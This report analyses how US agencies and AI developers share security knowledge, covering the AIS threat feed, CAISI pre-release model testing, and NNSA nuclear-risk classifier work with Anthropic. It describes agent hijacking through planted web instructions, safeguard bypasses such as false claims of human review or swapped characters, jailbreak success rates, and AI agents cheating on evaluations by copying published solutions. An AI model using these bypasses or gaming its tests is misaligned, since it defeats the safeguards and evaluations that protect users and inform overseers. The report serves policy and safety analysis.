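FireEye published its indicators for anyone to use. The government already had its own channel for such data, called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required DHS to set up a way for companies to send it threat information, and AIS began the next year. CISA runs AIS, and joining is free and voluntary.

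The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022) describes how the feed works. Participants sign an agreement and submit indicators in a machine-readable format. Software flags anything that might be personal information, and a CISA analyst removes it unless it bears directly on the threat. CISA also adds indicators from classified sources after removing the classified details. It then distributes the indicators in three collections: one for federal agencies, a public one for all participants, and one for organisations that have signed a separate cooperation agreement.

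The background to those indicators may stay classified. Participants told the auditors that most indicators came with too little context to act on.

The feed has also been unstable. Participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and indicators fell by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. CISA stopped promoting the feed in May 2022 without giving a reason. Most of the fall in indicators, however, came from the departure of one federal agency, which the inspector general did not name. That agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS.

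The figures for later years, from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), combine indicators with "defensive measures" (techniques for stopping a threat).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
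| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and passes on data from its own customers. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one, more than 4 million in each. If the yearly total of 10.3 million adds the collections together, as seems likely, the platform accounts for over 8 million of it, and many indicators may be counted twice.

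The feed's main supplier had therefore changed from a government agency to a company, but this does not show that companies had come to know more than the state. The agency that left may still share its data by other routes, and the number of indicators is a poor measure of their value. In 2020, DHS sent companies only 13,163 classified indicators through a separate service, compared with 12 million in the open feed. The 12 million figure is itself doubtful, because the auditors could not verify CISA's figures for that year.

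There is also no good evidence on how much the feed helps. The inspector general approached 135 participants, but only ten responded, none of them a federal agency. The participants it interviewed called the feed useful. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. CISA said in 2025 that it had no near-term plans to close AIS, even if the 2015 Act expired.

### A law that keeps expiring

Beyond the feed, the Act protects companies that share threat data with the government or with each other, though it does not require anyone to share. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists limits on liability, an exemption from public-records requests, and a guarantee that companies do not give up legal privileges by sharing. The Act also shields them from antitrust claims that rivals might otherwise face for exchanging information.

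The Act is in force in early December 2026 but will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It first lapsed for six weeks from the end of September 2025, and then briefly around the end of January 2026 (Center for a New American Security, *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, 2026). A spending law signed on 3 February renewed it retroactively until 30 September, and a stopgap bill then extended it to December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

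A longer renewal has wide support. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will agree to a long extension only with an amendment that bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint concerns past work by the agency CISA. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the Act, which has the same initials.

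The lapses seem to have done less damage than the Act's supporters feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, had not seen "too much change" in sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). But the alliance's members had already committed to sharing, and he thought the uncertainty might have put off newcomers. He also wants Congress to update the Act's definitions to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers.

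### How partial was the state's lead?

SolarWinds gives sceptics good reason to say that the state never had a general lead in cyber defence. Most of the evidence was on private networks, out of the NSA's reach. FireEye had both the records to recognise a foreign intelligence service and the engineers to find the back door. When it asked the intelligence agencies about the attackers' addresses, they could add nothing. The 2011 contractor pilot, in which the NSA's data added little, also supports the sceptics.

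Defenders of the agencies reply that evidence of who ordered an intrusion, or what will come next, lies mainly abroad, where the NSA can see more. The companies' testimony supports this. Microsoft had substantial evidence pointing to Russian foreign intelligence and none pointing elsewhere. FireEye would say only that the behaviour was most consistent with Russia. CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds had hired to investigate, could neither confirm nor rule out Russian involvement, because the attackers had removed the traces that usually identify them. Mandia said the government was best placed to establish who was responsible, and that only it could impose consequences.

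The agencies were allowed to look abroad, but they still missed this operation for more than a year. It was under way by October 2019, and Smith estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on it. If intelligence agencies are best at detecting plans, they would be expected to detect one that large. One failure does not show how often they succeed, though, and they have good reason to keep their successes secret. The government is sometimes first, as it was with the attempted theft from a contractor that Alexander described.

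The government's lead was therefore narrow, strongest on who the attackers were and what they were doing abroad, and weakest on what was happening inside American networks. Companies may now be getting less of what the government knows. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, and that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the software flaws it lists. He blamed staff and funding cuts for both.

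## US agreements to test AI models before release

A federal office that wants to test an AI model before its release has to ask the developer for access. Since August 2024, the US government has arranged this access through agreements with individual companies, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. For fifteen months, the government also required companies to report on their largest models, but it did not require them to let officials examine the models.

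### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden created this duty in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. The duty applied to any company training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

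A company above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department what training it planned, how it protected the training run, who held the model's weights, and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

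In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

The duty would have given officials the developer's own test results, which no developer has to hand over under the later agreements. It did not give them access to models or the power to delay a model's release. Few if any models on the market by January 2025 had crossed the threshold, so there is little experience to judge the duty by. It did show that a duty resting on an executive order is fragile, because the next president can cancel the order with a signature.

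### From two agreements to five

The testing office that grew out of the same order survived. On 29 August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

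The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their purpose. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the office's new name as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI then renegotiated the two agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it announced the three new ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes their aims as voluntary product improvements and a clear government understanding of what AI can do and the state of international competition.

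SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier laboratory now took part. That leaves out Meta, which NIST named in neither announcement.

The companies had several reasons to sign. The day before the May announcement, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on testing models before release, and officials confirmed this to Nextgov/FCW (*Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*). A company that expects a rule may prefer to help shape the tests first. Ronald Lewis of Black Duck, a software security firm, told SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the deals and stressed that they were voluntary.

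CAISI, a small office, tests American developers' models and also promotes those developers' interests abroad, two jobs that could conflict. According to NIST, its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and helping to ensure that the United States dominates international standards. No public evidence shows that this second job has softened a finding, but so few findings are public that outsiders could not easily tell.

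### How a test works

A test starts when the developer gives CAISI access to an unreleased model. NIST did not promise its testers a minimum number of days before launch in either announcement, so their testing time presumably depends on the company's schedule.

Developers frequently supply testers with a version of the model that has reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. An ordinary commercial model will normally refuse a tester's request for help with a nerve agent. The refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have given useful help. That ability matters because users find wording that gets around safeguards, and a thief who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Testers can use the version without safeguards to measure the ability, and the ordinary version to measure how hard it is to reach.

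Outsiders need to know how a model's safeguards work to test them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which worked with CAISI on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, said both companies had provided "non-public tooling and safeguard details". A voluntary arrangement can therefore give testers detailed information that ordinary customers don't get, if the company is willing.

The testers then have to interpret the results. A model that explains a dangerous procedure may be repeating a textbook, which adds little to what people could already find in a library. The testers therefore need to measure "uplift", meaning how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. Measuring uplift properly takes two groups of people, a realistic task and a good deal of time. The centre is still working out how to do it, and NIST is taking public comments on the centre's draft guidance for such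 studies until 22 February 2027.

Models can also cheat on tests. For example, an AI agent told to break into a practice computer might find a published solution online and copy it, and would then be scored for a hacking skill it did not use. CAISI has published research on cheating in agent evaluations, and the AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found such behaviour in its own evaluations. To catch cheating, someone has to read what the agent did step by step.

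CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from across the government who may join an evaluation and regularly give feedback. CAISI's partners include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. A machine-learning specialist can measure how well a model writes attack code, but an intelligence officer is better placed to say whether a foreign hacking group already has something as good. Through the taskforce, the government can combine its knowledge of adversaries with the access developers have granted.

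The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST said the agreements support such testing, while Nextgov/FCW went further and reported that the models "will be tested" there. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so other agencies probably lead the classified ones. Secrecy is unavoidable when the test questions would reveal sensitive information, as with nuclear weapons design. But a developer's engineers may then need a clearance to learn exactly what their model did wrong, which is the same difficulty the NSA had with its signatures in 2011.

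After a test, CAISI gives the developer its findings and suggestions, and the developer decides what to do about them. CAISI may not publish any of the results. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of two American models they had tested before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News. The centre still issues general guidance, such as a recent document on preparing for incidents while training and testing models.

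### What CAISI cannot demand

The agreements are voluntary, and NIST claimed no right in either announcement to any of the following:

- **Access.** A developer can decline to sign, or sign and hold back a particular model.
- **Training data.** CAISI can question a model without knowing what the developer trained it on. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score will be too high.
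- **Internal results.** A developer can keep its own test records to itself, and CAISI then has nothing to check its own results against.
- **A delay.** If CAISI finds something alarming the day before a launch, it can warn the company and the rest of the government. It cannot postpone the launch.

CAISI has to persuade developers to cooperate, but other parts of the government have stronger powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, against a developer.

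Car safety testing is a useful comparison, which ABC News also makes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. It can buy its test cars from dealers, so it tests the same cars that people drive. The government cannot buy an unreleased AI model with its safeguards off, because nobody sells one. Even after release, most customers of the leading American developers use the model over the internet and never hold a copy, so the company can change it after the test.

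Egan and colleagues expect the voluntary system to come under strain as AI improves and developers have more to lose by being open. They want the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing, to be used only if the voluntary system proves inadequate. They also warn that heavy rules based on speculative risks could hold back American companies but not foreign ones.

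There is a reasonable case for staying with voluntary agreements for now. A company under a legal duty may supply only what its lawyers conclude the law requires, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have shared internal details that no statute covers. But this argument relies on companies that are already willing to cooperate. Voluntary agreements don't help when a developer refuses, or when it cooperates on every model except the one it is worried about.

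### A flaw that OpenAI had dismissed

The clearest public sign of CAISI's skill is that it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user and can act on websites where the user has logged in. An attacker could have used the vulnerabilities to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites.

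OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were "useless" because other protections would block an attack, CyberScoop reported. CAISI's researchers got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company fixed the flaws within one business day.

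CAISI therefore knew something important about a company's product before the company did. Its staff had experience in both machine learning and computer security, a combination that NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* also emphasises. They did not rely on intercepted messages or secret sources. OpenAI already used outside testers it had selected, so CAISI was not simply the first outsider to look.

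CAISI's work with Anthropic revealed simpler weaknesses. According to SecureWorld, testers could get around the company's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by replacing some characters with others. Anthropic patched these weaknesses too.

These examples are biased toward flaws that companies fixed. Outsiders know about the ChatGPT Agent flaw in such detail because OpenAI chose to describe it, after fixing it, in a post about how well the collaboration was going. A company would be less eager to write about a flaw it could not fix or a warning it decided to ignore. The known cases are good evidence that CAISI can find serious problems, but they are little evidence of how often it does so or how companies respond when the remedy is expensive.

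### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI has released more numbers about models from China. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no agreement to test them because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. CAISI compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public. CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private, which makes it less likely that a developer had trained a model on the answers.

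The gap in ability was largest in software engineering and hacking tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One of the American models also achieved similar performance to DeepSeek at 35% lower cost on average.

The models differed more on security. When the testers used a common "jailbreak", wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In simulated hijacking attacks, agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the attacker's instructions. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing e-mails or ran malware in the simulations.

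A gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be explained by chance or the choice of a few questions. But the percentages depend on the jailbreak used, and a more determined attacker might do better against the American models too. The evaluation also came from an office whose mandate includes American dominance in AI standards, so readers have some reason to want it repeated independently, which other laboratories can do when a model is downloadable.

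CAISI has continued to evaluate Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It also tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. As a result, outsiders can learn more from CAISI about the models the US government distrusts than about the ones most Americans use.

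### Eleven million dollars

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11.0 million, slightly more than the $10 million that Congress set aside for it. The administration has asked for $28.0 million for fiscal 2027, even though it proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told Representative Obernolte in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The request is a third of the $84 million that the Institute for Progress estimated CAISI's existing assignments would cost.

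Computing power gives a closer comparison with a developer than total spending does. CAISI's entire current budget would buy fewer than 400 Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $30,000 each, while OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. CAISI needs far less computing power than OpenAI because it doesn't train frontier models, but testing an agent repeatedly on long tasks still takes a lot. A tester who can run only ten attempts at a task may miss an ability that shows up once in a hundred.

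CAISI has about thirty staff, compared with several thousand at OpenAI. Five developers release new models every few months, so a team this small has to choose what not to test.

Money would solve only part of the staffing problem. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, which qualifies them for the job but also makes them suspect. Collin Burns, who became director in April 2026, had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Burns moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job, according to SecureWorld, and lost it after four days because White House officials objected to the connection with Anthropic. The case may be unusual, since the administration was then in a bitter dispute with the company over military uses of its models, but it could still discourage other researchers from taking similar jobs.

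### Capability claims taken "on faith"

With so little money and so few people, the government may have to believe what developers say about their AI models rather than measure the models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Many of those who answered its open questions thought the government depended on industry. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) summed up the answers by saying that the national security community "is left to take capability claims on faith rather than measurement". One respondent pointed to "no independent capacity for evaluation", and others described chronic underinvestment in testing and no reliable way to benchmark frontier models.

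"On faith" is the researchers' phrase for what one cluster of respondents wrote when asked about the biggest gap in the community's understanding of AI. Respondents did not choose it from a list, and no percentage supports it. The researchers sorted the answers with the help of a language model, then read them in full to check. Cybersecurity Dive replaced "community" with "government" when it quoted the sentence, which makes the claim sound broader than it was.

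The respondents were well informed about national security. About 87% had served in the government, for a median of ten years, and 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Far fewer had first-hand experience of model testing. Of those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department but only 9% in the Commerce Department. That would be about nine people, some of whom may have worked in its export control bureau rather than at NIST.

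The sample was not random either. The researchers invited 350 people they found through their own networks and participants' suggestions, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured people who already thought AI policy important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The respondents may still be right, but their answers can't show how common the view is among officials.

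Respondents also worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. One wrote that the knowledge gap lets companies "shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". Several preferred information sharing between government and companies over a state-led "Manhattan Project", which they thought would tie the government more closely to a few firms. CAISI's agreements are roughly what they had in mind, but the agreements also make the government dependent on the companies, because every test before release needs the company's consent.

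The US government has some independent means of measuring frontier AI through CAISI. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count began with the first agreements. The ChatGPT Agent case shows that at least some of this work went beyond checking a company's figures.

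NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations took place before a model's release, how long they took, or how many led a developer to change or postpone anything. SecureWorld argued that CAISI's credibility should depend on whether its assessments change what companies release. The only such changes on the public record are fixes for a few flaws.

The survey and CAISI's record concern different people, so they conflict less than they appear to. CAISI's staff and the taskforce may know a model well, while an officer deciding whether to use it knows only the sales presentation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report particular worry about systems the military would rely on for critical functions. An army unit buys a model connected to its own data, maps and software, and testing the model alone cannot show how the whole system will behave. The armed forces need to test the whole system themselves,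 and the survey's respondents thought such testing was badly underfunded.

Sharing CAISI's results with the officials who buy AI would help with the simpler cases. CAISI has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate models when agencies procure them for USAi, a shared platform where federal staff can use commercial AI.

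## Testing AI on nuclear weapons knowledge that only the state holds

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal as part of the Energy Department, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. CAISI can hire people who know how to measure a model's hacking skills, but nearly everyone who can judge a model's answers about bomb design works for a government that has nuclear weapons.

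### Why neither could test alone

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone works it out, even someone who has never seen a government document. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them.

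Companies can hold Restricted Data if the government clears their staff and buildings. Contractors run the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore on those terms, and in June NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud with Amazon Web Services for Restricted Data at the secret level. But an uncleared Anthropic engineer cannot obtain design data to compare with Claude's answers, and a cleared one could not copy it into an ordinary company test file. An official also cannot tell an uncleared engineer whether Claude is right, because the reply would either confirm a secret or rule out a wrong path.

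Courts have not settled how far the law covers what private parties work out for themselves. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order that stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The journalist said he had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case months later, after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the question. The question would arise again if an AI model combined published physics into a correct weapon design, and the developer might not know that the model had done this.

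The NNSA, by contrast, lacked a secure way to question Claude. Its specialists could have used an ordinary customer account, but their questions would have gone to a company's servers, and a well-chosen question can itself reveal a secret. To ask freely, they needed a copy of Claude inside a classified system. Only Anthropic could supply one, and no law required it to. The agency can download an open-weight model without permission, but so can anyone else, and they can run it without any filter the agency recommends.

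The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, describes a similar gap. Participants said that policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, while developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave there. Several speakers called this a translation problem. They were mainly discussing AI in the command of nuclear forces, but the NNSA and Anthropic also had to translate secret knowledge into something a company could use.

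### From secret tests to a list of warning signs

The NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. In such an environment, testers can include classified details in their questions and compare the model's answers with what the weapons laboratories know.

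Claude's training data presumably contained no Restricted Data, apart from anything that had leaked. But a model can be dangerous without reciting a secret, because it might combine published facts or correct a user's mistake. A weapons specialist is best placed to notice when such help includes information the government keeps secret.

After a year of these tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's team work with it.

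A bomb-maker could learn from a very precise list of this kind which questions matter, so the NNSA probably left out details that would have made a better filter. The NSA can often remove the secret parts of its intelligence on hackers and still give companies something useful. This is harder in weapons design, where the useful part is often what has to stay secret.

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning. To test it, they needed conversations whose correct label they knew. The NNSA could not share classified material, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats, so they used invented conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted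 the classifier and repeated the process.

When Anthropic announced the project in August 2025, it was already running the classifier on some real Claude conversations. It also promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. As in the 2011 contractor pilot, the state passed the decisive knowledge to a company, but this time the company first had to give the state access to its product.

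### What the error rates mean

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that the classifier missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts. Anthropic reported that 96.2% of all labels were correct.

These three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of all prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%). Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the total was close to 300, about 220 prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

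Eighty prompts is a small sample for a claim of "zero false positives". When a test produces no errors in n attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is nearly 4% for 80 prompts.

An error rate of 4% would be tolerable if most nuclear conversations were harmful, as they were in the test, but in real life almost none are. Suppose that people have 100,000 conversations with Claude on nuclear subjects, and that ten of them seek help with a weapon. (Both numbers are invented.) If the classifier does as well as in the test, it will flag nine or ten of those ten. The number of harmless conversations it flags with them depends on its false-positive rate:

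| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of all flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 49% |

If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless conversations, more than 99 of every 100 flags would still be false. For about half of the flags to be real, it could wrongly flag only one in every 10,000 harmless conversations. To establish a rate that low, Anthropic would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless examples without an error.

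Once in use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then uses software to summarise several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were harmless. Such false alarms do little harm because they only lead to a second automated check. If Claude refused to answer whenever the classifier raised a flag, the same false alarm rate would hinder many engineering students.

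The 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed may matter more. If each of the ten dangerous conversations has a 5.2% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. The real chance could well be higher, because Anthropic describes its invented prompts as clear examples, and someone who wants a bomb has good reason to hide their intent. The classifier also cannot catch anything in conversations it does not monitor. If it monitored a tenth of conversations, it would catch about one of the ten dangerous ones. Anthropic did not say what percentage it monitored.

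Axios reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If any prompts served both purposes, the published score is too high. One later check avoided this problem. Anthropic's red-teamers, who had not been told about the classifier, sent Claude deliberately alarming prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. Anthropic did not say how many of these prompts there were.

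### Could a chatbot help anyone build a bomb?

Sceptics can argue that this testing guards against a remote danger. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no chatbot can supply. Making either takes large industrial plants that are hard to hide, and a government that can run such plants can hire its own physicists. Design knowledge was a weak barrier long before AI. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and in about three years they produced a design the laboratory considered credible.

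That experiment also supports the opposite view, since it took trained physicists and years of work, and a good enough model might reduce the need for both. A group that had stolen nuclear material would still have to turn it into a weapon, and a model's advice might help with that. A single success would be so destructive that even a slight increase in its likelihood could justify the tests, which cost little by comparison.

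If Claude gave the testers nothing dangerous, that may be because it lacked the knowledge, in which case the classifier blocks questions that Claude could not have answered usefully anyway. But Claude 3 Sonnet dates from early 2024, and AI has become far better at physics and mathematics since then, so the agency's findings from that time are a poor guide to today's models. A flag from the classifier can also reveal what a user is trying to do, whether or not the model can help.

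On balance, the scarcity of fissile material makes nuclear weapons one of the less likely ways for AI to cause mass deaths. There is still a good case for the state to test AI models, because only it can do so properly and there is no other way to find out whether that judgement needs to change.

### Who can check the result

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. The error rates come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. Neither the indicators nor the test prompts are public, and Anthropic's account of the project leaves out what the NNSA's red team found. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The paper is about frontier AI in general, but its objection also applies to a classifier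 whose test prompts are secret.

Defenders can rightly reply that publishing the questions would help the people the classifier is meant to catch, and that the NNSA already served as an outside check on the labels. But this does not justify withholding everything, because Anthropic could publish the number of harmless prompts, the share of traffic it monitors and the rate of false alarms in real use without revealing how to build anything. People with the right clearances could also repeat the secret part of the test. Britain would be an obvious partner, since it has its own weapons scientists and has exchanged nuclear weapons information with the United States under a treaty since 1958.

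Checking an AI's answers is easier in fields where the correct answers are not secret. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans, according to the office's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026. An outsider who tried this with nuclear weapons would need a specialist with a security clearance to say whether the plans would work.

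The arrangement also depended on the government's willingness to continue it. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The company had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The spokesperson did not say whether this included testing Claude for dangerous knowledge.

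Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the agency, but it could not replace the agency's judgement of a new model by hiring a consultant. In this field, the state can withhold its knowledge from a developer as easily as the developer can withhold its model from the state.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The government has tried a similar approach to chemical and biological risks. In 2024 the Commerce and Energy departments signed a memorandum under which CAISI and the national laboratories test frontier models using classified datasets, according to CSET, which wants this work to continue. The datasets' contents are secret, but the government plausibly knows things that companies do not, such as what terrorist groups have tried and where they failed.

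The state's advantage is much smaller in biological and chemical weapons than in nuclear weapons. Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so a university laboratory's discovery about a virus is not automatically secret. Journals publish methods, and public databases hold the genetic sequences of many dangerous pathogens. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, includes public lists of toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. Universities, drug companies and chemical firms have much of the practical skill.

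A developer can find virology experts without going to the government. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 credits the Center for AI Safety with contributing to the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. Outside researchers can also run such a test, so they rely less on what the company or the state tells them.

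The companies have also acted first. Several frontier developers recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons, according to Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*. They argue that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond.

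The danger from a well-informed chatbot may be greater in biology, because growing a pathogen requires nothing as scarce as plutonium. A classifier's false alarms would also do more harm, since far more people have legitimate questions about viruses than about warheads. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations about biology would produce 10,000 false alarms, many of them presumably involving students, doctors and vaccine researchers. The government's classified data can help determine which biology questions deserve concern, but university and company scientists are at least as well placed to say which ones are normal.

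## AI developers that found security weaknesses before the government: Mythos Preview and the 2026 cryptography findings

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and offered it only to a limited group of organisations. Anthropic discovered this danger itself and told the government, whereas in the nuclear tests the state already knew what was dangerous and needed the company's model to look for it. Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI also told the government about weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption that unreleased models had found.

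### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's researchers put a program's source code on an isolated computer, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. It then produced a bug report and often an exploit, working code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this succeeded on almost every piece of software the researchers tried, including several major libraries of encryption code.

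By the day of the announcement, Anthropic had counted thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

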